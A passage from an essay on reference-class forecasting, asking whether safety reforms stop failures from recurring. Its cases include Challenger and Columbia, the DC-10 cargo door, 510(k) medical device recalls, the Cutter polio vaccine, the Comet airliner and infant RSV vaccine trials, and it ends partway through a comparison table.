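- After operators lost control of the chain reaction in EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho, designers had to ensure that a rise in power would tend to damp itself.
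- After the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, the industry adopted the principle of several barriers against the release of radiation.
- After Three Mile Island, plants got their own control-room simulators, risk models and new emergency instructions.
- After Fukushima, designers began work on reactors that could stay cool for long periods without mains or generator power.

People cite such examples to show that the old record is out of date. The examples are also past cases in which someone claimed that a reform had fixed the problem, and a regulator can check whether it had.

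Suppose she finds 30 comparable reforms, and the failure each was meant to prevent returned in 9 cases, or 30 percent. The new oversight is meant to block the causes of 6 of her 8 past failures. If it works completely 70 percent of the time and does nothing otherwise, she should expect 3.8 failures in 40 deployments (2 + 6 × 0.3), or 9.5 percent. That is less than half the old base rate but still far above the developer's 1 percent.

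The regulator has to decide what counts as the return of an old failure. Chernobyl blew up after a runaway rise in power, in a reactor that did not reliably damp such a rise. A critic could call this a repeat of EBR-I, while a proponent could say the rule was sound and the Soviet designers had not followed it. Cores have also melted since Three Mile Island, but through different sequences of events. Proponents will want to define the sequence narrowly, so that few later failures match it, and critics will want to define it broadly. The regulator should choose the definition before looking at the outcomes, or count both ways and report the difference.

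She also has to record how much people used each technology after its reform, because a short run without a failure is weak evidence that the reform worked. A reform belongs on the list as undecided if the technology has had little use since, either because the reform is recent or because the maker soon withdrew the product.

### Why the list will be biased

A list of past cases assembled from memory will contain too many failures. When a disaster repeats, investigators dig up the earlier warnings and the promises that followed, and the reform becomes famous for not working. When a reform works, there is no new disaster to investigate, and after twenty years few people remember the problem it solved. Suppose that 20 of 100 reforms failed and 80 succeeded, and that a historian hears of 18 of the failures but only 12 of the successes. Failures would make up 60 percent of the historian's list,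 three times the true rate.

Other biases favour the proponent. An organisation that promised to prevent a failure has a motive to describe the next one as a new kind of accident. Operators may catch near-repeats in time and never publish them, although each would be evidence that the danger remains. Technologies that do badly can also drop out of the record. Theising and colleagues had a similar problem, since only 48 percent of their companies were still in the data after ten years. The biases on the two sides won't necessarily cancel out.

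The best protection is to start with a list made before the results were known, such as all the recommendations that an accident investigation agency issued in a given decade. The regulator can draw reforms from it at random and check what happened after each one. This takes longer than collecting well-known cases, but it will turn up successes that people rarely write about. It will also turn up recommendations that nobody carried out. Those belong in the count if the question is how often a promised reform prevents a repeat, since the reform the regulator is judging is usually still a promise.

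### Using several classes at once

In his 2023 interview, Kahneman advised picking more than one reference class and comparing them, and he thought Flyvbjerg would agree. If the classes give similar estimates, the result is probably about right. If they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder. Following this advice, the regulator would compare the rate for medical devices with the rates for battery-powered products, the developer's earlier releases and past reforms, and then ask what explains the differences.

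In the nuclear case, much of the gap comes from early reactors and from whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Someone deciding about a modern light-water reactor has good reason to leave out the gas-cooled reactors of the 1960s, but much weaker reason to leave out Fukushima, since regulators had repeatedly declared that type of reactor safe.

Often the choice of class won't affect the decision. If every plausible class gives a risk above what the regulator can accept, or every one gives a risk below it, she doesn't need to decide which is best. The most favourable row of the nuclear table has one accident per 11,000 reactor-years. A maker who claims one per 1.6 million is claiming to be about 150 times safer than that, and would have to explain an even larger improvement under any other class.

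## Reforms after which the failure returned

Two of the best-known failed reforms followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and a near-disaster on a DC-10 airliner in 1972. Because they are famous for failing, they cannot show how often reforms fail. But official investigators examined the accidents before and after each reform, and their reports show what people promised after the first accident and which premise of the "this time is different" argument proved false. Recalls of American medical devices provide thousands of cases, but much less detail about what went wrong in each.

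### Challenger and Columbia

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of its booster rockets, and in unusually cold weather one of the joints leaked hot gas. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but managers had come to accept the damage.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, noticed that in many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them when NASA managers and the booster manufacturer held a teleconference the day before the launch. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

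Among its nine recommendations, the commission told NASA to change the faulty joint and have independent experts oversee the new design. It told NASA to fly only as often as its resources allowed, because reliance on the shuttle had created "relentless pressure" to fly more. It also called for a safety office, independent of the shuttle programme, with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency.

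About a year later, NASA reported that it had set up the office under a new associate administrator, who answered directly to the head of the agency. It expected to increase its safety staff by about 24 percent in 1987 and about 35 percent in 1988. It also planned audits, a shared database of faults and a way for employees to report dangers outside their normal chain of command.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the damage and Columbia broke up, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), found that the safety office had never received the direct authority that the Rogers Commission wanted. Safety staff still got their funding from the programmes and centres they were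 supposed to check. In NASA's own account of the reforms, the new safety director at each centre reported to the head of that centre, so anyone who compared that account with the commission's recommendation could have seen the gap some 16 years before Columbia.

Nobody had invited safety staff to the 1986 teleconference about launching Challenger. They did attend the meetings about the foam strike on Columbia in 2003, but the board found that they were passive and did not pass on engineers' concerns. Schedule pressure had also returned. NASA was trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and it gave managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

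Managers had again got used to a fault. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam came off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The shuttles kept coming back, so managers treated the foam as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual redefining of an abnormal event as normal "the normalization of deviance". According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, she wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents.

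Vaughan had developed her theory by studying Challenger, so it is unsurprising that she found the same pattern in Columbia. Investigators can also find faults in almost any organisation after an accident. But the finding about the safety office does not depend on her theory or on hindsight, because the commission had asked NASA to give the office a specific power and NASA had not done so.

People can reasonably disagree about whether Columbia was a repeat failure. The new booster joints held on all 110 remaining shuttle flights, so the physical fault never returned. But the board thought the organisational fault had returned, writing that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" (quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*).

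The reforms may well have made the shuttle safer, but the flight record is only weak evidence that they did. NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25, the rate up to and including Challenger, such a run would have had only a 3 percent chance of happening. But that rate is probably too high, because it comes from a record that stops just after a disaster. At a constant risk of 2 in 113, the overall rate up to and including Columbia, a run of 87 would happen about one time in five.

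The reform depended on people operating the oversight as described, but NASA never carried out part of the reform, and other parts weakened with time. The board expected the same to happen after Columbia, warning that NASA's renewed energy would "inevitably dissipate over time".

Such a decline can undo most of a reform's benefit. Suppose that new oversight would have stopped 80 percent of the failures behind the regulator's 20 percent base rate. If operators run it properly nine times in ten, the risk falls to 5.6 percent. If they do so only three times in ten a decade later, the risk rises to 15.2 percent, although the written rules are the same. An estimate that was right when the regulator approved the system can therefore become much too low.

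In January 2026, before the Artemis II flight around the moon, NASA believed that changes made after Challenger and other disasters were enough to keep the crew safe, according to Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026).

### The DC-10 cargo door

The rear cargo door of the DC-10 opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft would push it open unless the latches held. An electric motor closed four latches around rollers on the door frame. A worker then pulled down a handle on the outside, which was supposed to slide a locking pin behind each latch, close a small vent in the door and turn off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, they were supposed to block the pins. The handle would then not close and the vent would stay open, so the aircraft could not build up pressure.

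On 12 June 1972 in Detroit, a worker could not close the handle on an American Airlines DC-10, so he forced it with his knee. The vent door looked crooked, but a mechanic let the aircraft go. Tests later showed that a force of about 120 pounds could bend the mechanism enough to close the handle without the pins in place. The bending could also turn off the warning light. The handle, vent and light all relied on the same linkage, so one hard push could defeat what looked like three separate safeguards.

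The door blew off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The cargo hold lost its pressure at once, and the air still in the cabin pushed the floor down into it. This damaged the cables running through the floor to the tail and the rear engine. The crew managed to land, and 11 of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American air accidents but cannot order changes.)

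Three airlines had reported that the latch motors sometimes failed, and two weeks before the accident the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had advised its customers to fit thicker wiring. The change was voluntary, and American Airlines had not yet made it.

On 6 July 1972 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require two changes. One was a lock that made it "physically impossible" to close the handle unless the pins were in place. The other was vents between the cabin and the hold, to reduce the pressure on the floor if the door was lost. The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours. He wrote that complete venting might not be feasible, but that he would consider the recommendation.

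None of this was compulsory. The FAA's history of the accidents says the agency had written an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey, but never released it. McDonnell Douglas proposed issuing service bulletins, which airlines could ignore, and the FAA agreed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) reports that the administrator settled the matter personally with the president of the company's Douglas division. McDonnell Douglas was then competing with Boeing and Lockheed to sell wide-bodied jets, and publicity about a dangerous door could have lost it orders.

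On 3 March 1974, almost 21 months after Windsor, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. Its rear cargo door blew off at about 11,000 feet. The floor collapsed and cut the control cables to the tail. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds after the door blew off, killing all 346 people aboard.

French investigators found that the door lacked a support plate, which one of the 1972 bulletins had specified to stop anyone from forcing the handle. McDonnell Douglas had recorded the plate as fitted. Someone had also set the locking pins wrongly, so that the handle closed with normal force even though the latches were not fully shut. A badly adjusted switch turned off the cockpit light. Another modification had added a window for checking the pins, but it was too small to give a good view, and nobody looked through it before take-off.

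The two accidents began in almost the same way. France's air accident agency, the BEA, attributes the different outcomes to the weight on the floor. The part of the floor that collapsed over Windsor was under a lounge with no passengers, while the floor over Paris was heavily loaded. A regulator who judged the danger by the injuries at Windsor would have greatly underestimated it.

Three premises proved false in this case. The people responsible did not carry out the reform as promised, since at least one aircraft still lacked the plate long after the 300 hours had passed. The reform was also too weak. The French commission judged the changes to the lock inadequate even apart from the missing plate, and nobody had added the vents. Finally, faulty work on the door created a new danger. In the Windsor case a worker had to force the handle, but the worker in Paris noticed nothing unusual.

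The FAA made the fix voluntary, but a binding order would have prevented the crash only if somebody had opened the door and looked. The paperwork for this aircraft listed the plate as installed, so an airline could have sincerely reported that it had obeyed the order. Two FAA officials met Turkish officials in Ankara in April 1974 and said that in retrospect the changes should have been mandatory, according to the US Department of State's *Visit of FAA DC-10 Experts* (1974).

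A mandatory order would also have had to require an adequate fix. Three days after the crash, the FAA required airlines to follow the 1972 bulletins. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) called this the first mandatory action on the door and expected it to reduce the risk substantially, but said it still fell short of the 1972 recommendation. NTSB staff had inspected several newly modified aircraft and found the pins hard to see through the window even with a flashlight. McDonnell Douglas had offered a lock that would satisfy the NTSB since October 1973, more than four months before the crash, but airlines did not have to install it.

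The FAA's argument about the floor was more serious. Its officials in Ankara said that no modern jet's floor could survive the loss of such a door at full pressure, and that venting was impractical. The NTSB had already replied that even partial venting might keep the floor from collapsing completely or reduce the damage to the cables. Both could be right, because the FAA was discussing whether a floor could survive the worst case, while the NTSB wanted to give pilots a better chance of keeping control.

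### Medical devices with recalled predecessors

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market without a clinical trial. Under the 510(k) procedure, the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more devices already on sale, called predicates. The maker of a new hip implant, for example, can rely on the record of an older one. The maker is therefore arguing that this time is the same, the reverse of the developer's usual argument in safety disputes.

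A predicate can be a device that its maker has recalled, even for a fault that could kill. A company that relies on such a predicate has to claim that its device is similar enough to the old one to need no trial, but different enough to avoid the fault that led to the recall. Both claims can be true if the fault was in one part and the company has replaced it. But *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) points out that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. A new device can therefore pass even if it is as dangerous as the old one.

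*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices cleared under 510(k) that had undergone the FDA's most serious type of recall, for a high probability of serious harm or death, between 2017 and 2021. It identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, 56 of which (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same type. It also examined 265 later devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Compared with matched controls, devices based on a predicate with a recall of this type had 6.40 times the risk of such a recall themselves (95 percent confidence interval: 3.59 to 11.40).

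Such recalls are rare, so the absolute risk is much less alarming than the ratio. If a comparable device has a 1 percent chance of one, a device with a recalled predicate has about a 6 percent chance. That is still a large difference for a regulator deciding which applications to examine closely.

Everhart and colleagues used a larger sample and a broader definition of a recall in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*. They studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Makers had recalled 11.4 percent of them by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Only 0.8 percent of the devices cited three or more such predicates.

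They also found a slightly lower risk when the newest predicate was older. This may be because faults have had more time to emerge in a device that has been on the market longer, but older predicates may also be more common in fields where the technology changes slowly.

Both studies show that recalls run in families of devices, but there are several possible reasons:

- The new device may have copied the fault.
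- The same company may have made both devices in a badly run factory.
- Doctors and inspectors may look harder for problems in products that resemble a recalled one.
- Some kinds of device may simply be more dangerous than others, so that old and new versions both have many recalls.

The last of these can produce a large ratio even if devices inherit no risk from their predicates. Suppose that 10 percent of infusion pumps and 1 percent of wound dressings have a serious recall, whether or not their predicates were recalled. Suppose also that 400 of 500 pumps have a recalled predicate, but only 100 of 5,000 dressings do. Devices with a recalled predicate would then have a recall rate of 8.2 percent, about seven times the 1.2 percent rate of the others.

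Kadakia and colleagues compared similar devices to reduce this problem, so it probably doesn't explain their whole result. But matching controls only for the features researchers match on, and factory quality is hard to find in a public database. To show that the old failure had returned, researchers would need to compare the reasons for the two recalls. If the old pump was recalled for a faulty battery and the new one for a software error, the battery fix may have worked.

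For the same reason, nobody can say which premise failed in a typical case. A recalled predicate is still a useful warning, because the regulator can raise her estimate of the risk without knowing why it was recalled. But she needs to know why before she can judge whether the maker's proposed fix will help.

A device can have so many predecessors that calling it "equivalent" means very little. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through 50 devices of 15 types, including an operating-table accessory and a simple tool for separating tissue. They also describe a metal hip implant that combined features from several earlier devices. Each feature had a reassuring record, but the implant's makers never tested the combination in patients, and later had to recall it because it shed metal particles.

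### Why stricter oversight can look worse

Medical devices that went through a stricter procedure had more recalls than those cleared by comparison, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had expected fewer, as would follow if clearance by comparison lets old faults through. They tracked 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. A small minority had gone through the stricter procedure, premarket approval, in which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial.

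| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Most serious type of recall | 0.8 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6 percent | 32.0 percent |
| Estimated chance of a most-serious recall within nine years | 0.9 percent | 5.8 percent |

Dubin and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the rate of recall and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls.

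The FDA requires premarket approval for the most dangerous devices, such as implanted pacemakers, while powered wheelchairs and other moderate-risk products usually go through 510(k). The groups therefore differed in risk before anyone reviewed them. Statisticians call this *confounding*: a third factor, in this case the danger of the device, affects both the oversight it receives and how often it fails. Comparing the groups' failure rates therefore doesn't show that clinical trials are useless or harmful, as a critic of regulation might conclude.

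The raw comparison can mislead. Suppose 12 percent of pacemakers would have a serious recall without a strict review, and 6 percent have one with it. If 1 percent of wheelchairs have such a recall after the easier review, the strictly reviewed devices will look six times worse, even though the strict review prevented half of their serious recalls.

Comparing devices within one medical field removes only part of the problem. Among heart devices in Dubin and colleagues' data, 9.6 percent of those with premarket approval had a recall of the most serious kind, compared with 1.8 percent of the rest, but in cardiology, too, the stricter procedure is for riskier products. The pattern was reversed in orthopaedics, where 1 of 24 devices with premarket approval had a recall, compared with 10.8 percent of those with 510(k) clearance. With only 24 devices in the first group, that difference could easily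 be chance.

More recent evidence supports the explanation based on device risk. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, examined devices that all went through the easier procedure. Makers had recalled 4.1 percent of lasers and similar equipment but 14.6 percent of implants and fixation devices. The second group had only 41 devices, but the difference in recall rates over time remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Recall rates can evidently differ as much between types of device as between the two procedures. Dhawan and colleagues also attribute the earlier result to the greater risk of the devices that need premarket approval rather than to a defect in the procedure.

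Recall counts also depend partly on how hard people look for faults. Devices with premarket approval are more often studied after they reach the market, which can uncover faults that would go unnoticed in other devices. Some harmful products are never formally recalled. Dubin and colleagues mention Essure, a sterilisation implant that its maker withdrew from sale without a recall. A reform that improves monitoring could therefore raise the number of recalls while making patients safer.

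In the same data, 32 percent of the 3,012 recalled devices with 510(k) clearance had more than one recall, as did 31 percent of the 84 recalled devices with premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues did not know the reasons for the later recalls, so these figures do not show how often repairs fail.

A better test of strict oversight would compare similar devices before and after a change in the rules. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device from one procedure to the other, which changes the review while the danger of the product stays roughly the same. Researchers would still have to account for makers who leave the market to avoid the stricter review, since the remaining devices might already have been safer before the change.

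## Reforms after which the failure did not return

In the 1950s, a polio vaccine gave children polio and an airliner's cabin burst at a window. The reforms that followed have lasted, and few people now worry about either failure. A third effort, to make a safe vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), has succeeded for adults but may have failed for infants.

### Polio vaccine after the Cutter incident

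The US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day researchers announced that it had passed a large field trial. Manufacturers inactivated the poliovirus in the vaccine with formaldehyde so that it would provoke immunity without causing disease. Within two weeks, health officials in Illinois and California reported polio in newly vaccinated children. The children had all received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, one of six licensed makers, and on 27 April the Surgeon General asked the company to recall it.

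The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) counted 59 cases of paralysis among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, and 19 among nearly 5 million who had received other makers' vaccines, a rate about 38 times lower. In 43 of 55 Cutter cases, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection, which would be unlikely if the children had caught polio elsewhere. Later estimates vary. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* (2022) gives 220,000 infections, 164 people paralysed and 10 dead, while Offit, in *Companies, Courts and Cutter Case*, gives 200 paralysed.

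Offit explains that some live virus survived because poor filtration had left cell debris in the fluid, which shielded it from the formaldehyde. The problem extended beyond Cutter. When investigators combined the manufacturers' records, they found that inactivation "did not always follow the predicted course", and that live virus quite often turned up after the process should have finished. Officials had missed this because makers sent them records only of the batches they wanted to sell, not of those they had thrown away.

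A warning had come a year earlier, in March 1954, when two of the first six experimental batches that the government's laboratory tested contained live virus, and two more failed the makers' own tests. The organisers of the field trial, who had already arranged for three laboratories to test each batch, delayed the trial by four weeks to review more vaccine. They used vaccine from only the two largest makers. After licensing, the government released most batches on the basis of the makers' paperwork, and had finished its own tests for live virus on only about half. Cutter's vaccine had not been in the trial, so the trial's good record came from other companies' vaccine, which had been checked more closely than the vaccine the public later received.

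The Public Health Service changed both the manufacturing process and the tests within weeks. Makers had to take samples in a uniform way and test for live virus at two critical points, including in the final containers. The government also planned to:

- turn its advisory standards into binding regulations;
- send scientists into the plants while vaccine was in production;
- move vaccine control into a separate division with more staff;
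- keep a new national unit that investigated every reported polio case.

These measures dealt with different weaknesses. Better filtration removes the debris that protected the virus, a more sensitive test can catch a batch in which inactivation has failed anyway, and a scientist inside the plant can ask about the discarded batches.

The reformed vaccine was soon used less in the United States than its age suggests, because doctors switched in the 1960s to Albert Sabin's vaccine, which contained weakened live virus. That virus occasionally regained its strength and paralysed someone. Since 2000, American children, roughly 90 million so far, have received only inactivated vaccine. If Cutter-type failures had continued at their 1955 rate of 59 per 5.4 million people vaccinated, about 1,000 of those children would have been paralysed, but nobody has reported a case. The vaccine has improved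 in other ways since 1955, so the new tests can't fully explain this record, but it is a long one and the failure would be hard to miss.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in Britain on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard, and an Indian court of inquiry blamed the storm. In January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35.

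De Havilland then modified the fleet without knowing the cause. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* quotes the company's aim to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". These possibilities included engine fires, gusts and metal fatigue (cracking under repeated loads) in the wings, but not fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

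To find the cause, engineers put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The fuselage split at the corner of a squarish window after 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones. Engineers then found the same kind of fatigue crack at a roof window in the wreckage from Elba. The aircraft lost at Elba and Naples had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

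De Havilland had tested a cabin for fatigue before the Elba crash, and it had lasted 16,000 cycles. But the company had already pumped that cabin to twice the normal pressure to prove its strength, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had had this treatment, so the test overstated the cabin's life by a factor of more than ten. De Havilland had gone well beyond the strength tests that the rules required, so the mistake was not due to carelessness. A demanding test could mislead the regulator in the same way if a developer sends a specimen that differs from the product on sale.

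Later Comets had oval windows, which spread the stress more evenly. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Boeing and other manufacturers had meanwhile adopted "fail-safe" designs, in which neighbouring parts carry the load if one part cracks.

Whether the failure returned depends on how broadly one defines it. Fatigue cracks at the corner of a square window have not destroyed another airliner, but fatigue has caused several later accidents, including one in 1977 in which a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail. The hardest case to classify is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage in 1988, after fatigue cracks had spread through skin whose bonded joints had separated. This was again fatigue in a pressurised cabin, but it started in a different place and for a different reason. The accident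 was also less deadly. The crew landed the aircraft, and one of the 95 people aboard died.

### The fall in fatal air accidents

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 5 by 1969, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. At the 2012–2016 rate, the later period would have had about 49 fatal accidents instead of about 30. The rate has fallen roughly 200-fold since 1959, although the early figures cover only jets and IATA's also include turboprops.

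Single years are much less informative. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, more than the five-year average of six, but at the rate for 2021–2025 a year with that many flights should have about seven. The counts also depend on definitions:

- IATA's eight included four turboprops.
- The UN's aviation agency counted four fatal accidents, according to Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025*.
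- Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three. It leaves out Air India Flight 171, in which 241 people aboard died, because officials had not yet classified the accident.

This hardly affects the long trend. Boeing's figures also show that the fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in the last decade than in the one before.

It is much harder to say which reforms caused the improvement. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* points to the technology in each new generation of aircraft. Werfelman also describes confidential reporting systems, accident investigation courses and campaigns against particular kinds of crash. The total can also fall even when some reforms fail. The DC-10 crash near Paris happened during this long improvement, because of a fault that investigators had identified almost two years earlier. A proponent who cites aviation's record therefore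 has good evidence that an industry can learn, but weak evidence that any particular reform will work.

The industry also doesn't always collect the evidence it needs. IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of accident reports for 2019–2023 as international rules require, and only 19 percent in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate. Airlines on IATA's own safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Part of that gap may exist because safer airlines are more likely to seek an audit.

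### RSV vaccines

RSV infects almost every child by the age of three and kills an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 children under five each year, mostly in poorer countries. In the 1960s, researchers gave infants a vaccine made from RSV inactivated with formalin, a formaldehyde solution. In one trial, 80 percent of the vaccinated children who later caught the virus needed hospital treatment, compared with 5 percent of the control group. Two of the vaccinated children died.

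The FDA's *Considerations for Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) Vaccine Safety in Pediatric Populations* (2024) describes the explanations scientists have since developed. The virus enters cells using a surface protein called F, which changes shape in the process. The old vaccine presented only the later shape, and children made plenty of antibodies that stuck to the protein but few that stopped the virus from infecting cells. The ineffective antibodies may then have formed clumps in the lungs and caused inflammation. Animal studies also suggest that the vaccine pushed the immune system towards an allergy-like reaction called a Th2 response. The FDA says that nobody fully understands the mechanism.

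This work suggested locking the F protein in its earlier shape as a remedy. In animals, the locked protein produced about as much virus-blocking antibody as a natural infection. The FDA approved two vaccines of this kind for people aged 60 and over in May 2023. In August it approved one of them for use in pregnancy, so that mothers would pass antibodies to their babies. Trials in older adults, with roughly 25,000 to 35,000 participants each, found no sign that the vaccines made the disease worse.

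These results are good evidence that the vaccines are safe for adults, but they hardly test whether the 1960s failure could return. Almost every adult has already had RSV, and a first infection appears to protect against the dangerous reaction. The people at risk are infants who have never had the virus. They had received antibodies from their mothers but not the vaccine itself, so even millions of safe adult doses would not show how infants react to being vaccinated.

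In 2017, the FDA's advisers discussed how to test new vaccines in infants. Developers were to look for signs of the old reaction in animals, then vaccinate adults and older children, and finally small groups of infants. Each trial would have a safety board and a rule for stopping. Moderna followed these steps with two vaccines that carry genetic instructions for the locked protein. Neither showed warning signs in mice or cotton rats. Children aged 8 months and over then went through a full RSV season with no sign of the reaction, and the safety board allowed Moderna to vaccinate infants aged 5 to 7 months.

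In July 2024 two severe cases triggered the stopping rule, and Moderna paused the trial. By November, 5 of the 40 infants given the lower dose had developed severe RSV illness, compared with 1 of the 20 in the matching placebo group. One vaccinated infant needed a ventilator, but all six recovered.

These numbers are weak evidence that the vaccines caused harm. Two thirds of the infants had received a vaccine, so at least five of the six severe cases would fall among them about one time in three even if it made no difference. The observed split is only about 1.5 times as likely if the vaccines triple the risk as if they have no effect. Someone who put the chance of such harm at 20 percent before the trial should raise it to about 27 percent. That can still be a good reason to stop giving an experimental vaccine to healthy infants, particularly after what happened in the 1960s.

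The same figures suggest that the new vaccines are much less dangerous than the old one. Nineteen of the 40 infants fell ill with RSV, and 4 of them needed hospital treatment. At the rate in the 1960s trial, about 15 would have needed it. Only 54 infants in this age group had received either vaccine when the trial stopped, because Moderna had enrolled them in stages. The new oversight therefore kept the number of children at risk small, even though it may not have prevented the old failure from returning.

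As of December 2024, the FDA still said that the cause and mechanism of the imbalance "have not been established". By then, Moderna had ended its programme for young children who had never had RSV, and the FDA had paused enrolment of children under two in all American RSV vaccine trials. The FDA's advisers concluded that research should continue with awareness of the dangers, according to *RSV Vaccine Research in Infants May Proceed With Caution* (2025), a summary by the Pediatric Infectious Diseases Society.

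In the trial, vaccinated children generally had far more virus-blocking antibody than those on placebo, which the old vaccine had failed to achieve. So if the new vaccines did make the disease worse, a lack of this antibody may not fully explain why. But nobody had measured the immune responses of the five severe cases between vaccination and illness. In tests on a few of the older children, those who had never had RSV showed possible signs of a Th2 response, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

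Another finding was that one dose of the vaccine did not raise antibodies against one strain of RSV in nine children who had received nirsevimab, an antibody injection that already protects many infants from the virus. In six children who had not received it, the dose raised those antibodies about 60-fold. Developers will have to solve this problem too, even if the vaccine turns out to be safe.

### Whether organisations learn from failure

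*Failing to learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), the largest study of learning across the rocket industry, examined orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. It tested separately how an organisation's past failures and past successes affected its later performance. Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and on their earlier experience.

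This supports the proponent's claim that a past failure can make the next system safer. But chance could produce some of the same pattern. If a rocket maker's true failure rate is 10 percent and it loses three rockets out of ten in one year, it will probably do better the next year whether or not it learns anything. The study also measured overall launch results. An organisation can improve these while leaving an old fault in place, or fix that fault and suffer from a new one.

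Lessons do not always pass from one company to another. *The Space Review*'s "All things old are new again" points out that SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit, and that some of the causes resembled those of rocket failures decades earlier. A proponent who says the industry has learned from a disaster therefore has to show that the developer in question has learned from it too.

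Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that serious errors push firms towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation, and that firms later swing back. They studied 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. After a serious drug error, a firm ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results. As public attention moved on and no similar error occurred, its managers began to feel secure and turned to developing new products or cutting costs.

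Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists other causes of forgetting, including staff turnover, reorganisation and new leaders. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) applies the finding to NASA and the oil company BP. The extension is plausible, but neither organisation is a drug company, and people remember both for repeating their mistakes.

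The two studies' findings about how long lessons last are compatible, because knowledge from failure can fade more slowly than knowledge from success and still fade. The studies also measured different things. Haunschild and her colleagues tracked what firms paid attention to, and larger trials and more publications are only indirect signs of safety. A firm whose engineers have already fixed a fault may be able to spend less time on it without much danger. The finding is most worrying for reforms that work only while people keep paying attention, such as a review board.

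### What separated the lasting reforms from the others

The table compares these reforms with the two that failed, the new safety office after Challenger and the changes to the DC-10's cargo door. The Comet appears twice because de Havilland's first modifications failed and the later ones did not. Several entries are matters of judgment.

| Reform | Cause understood | Fix tested directly | Independent check | Fast feedback | Attention lasted | Failure returned |
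|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | Mostly | Yes, on each batch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known case |
| Comet, first changes | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Too soon to tell | Yes, within 16 days |
| Comet, after the tank test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the tank | Yes | Not at the windows |
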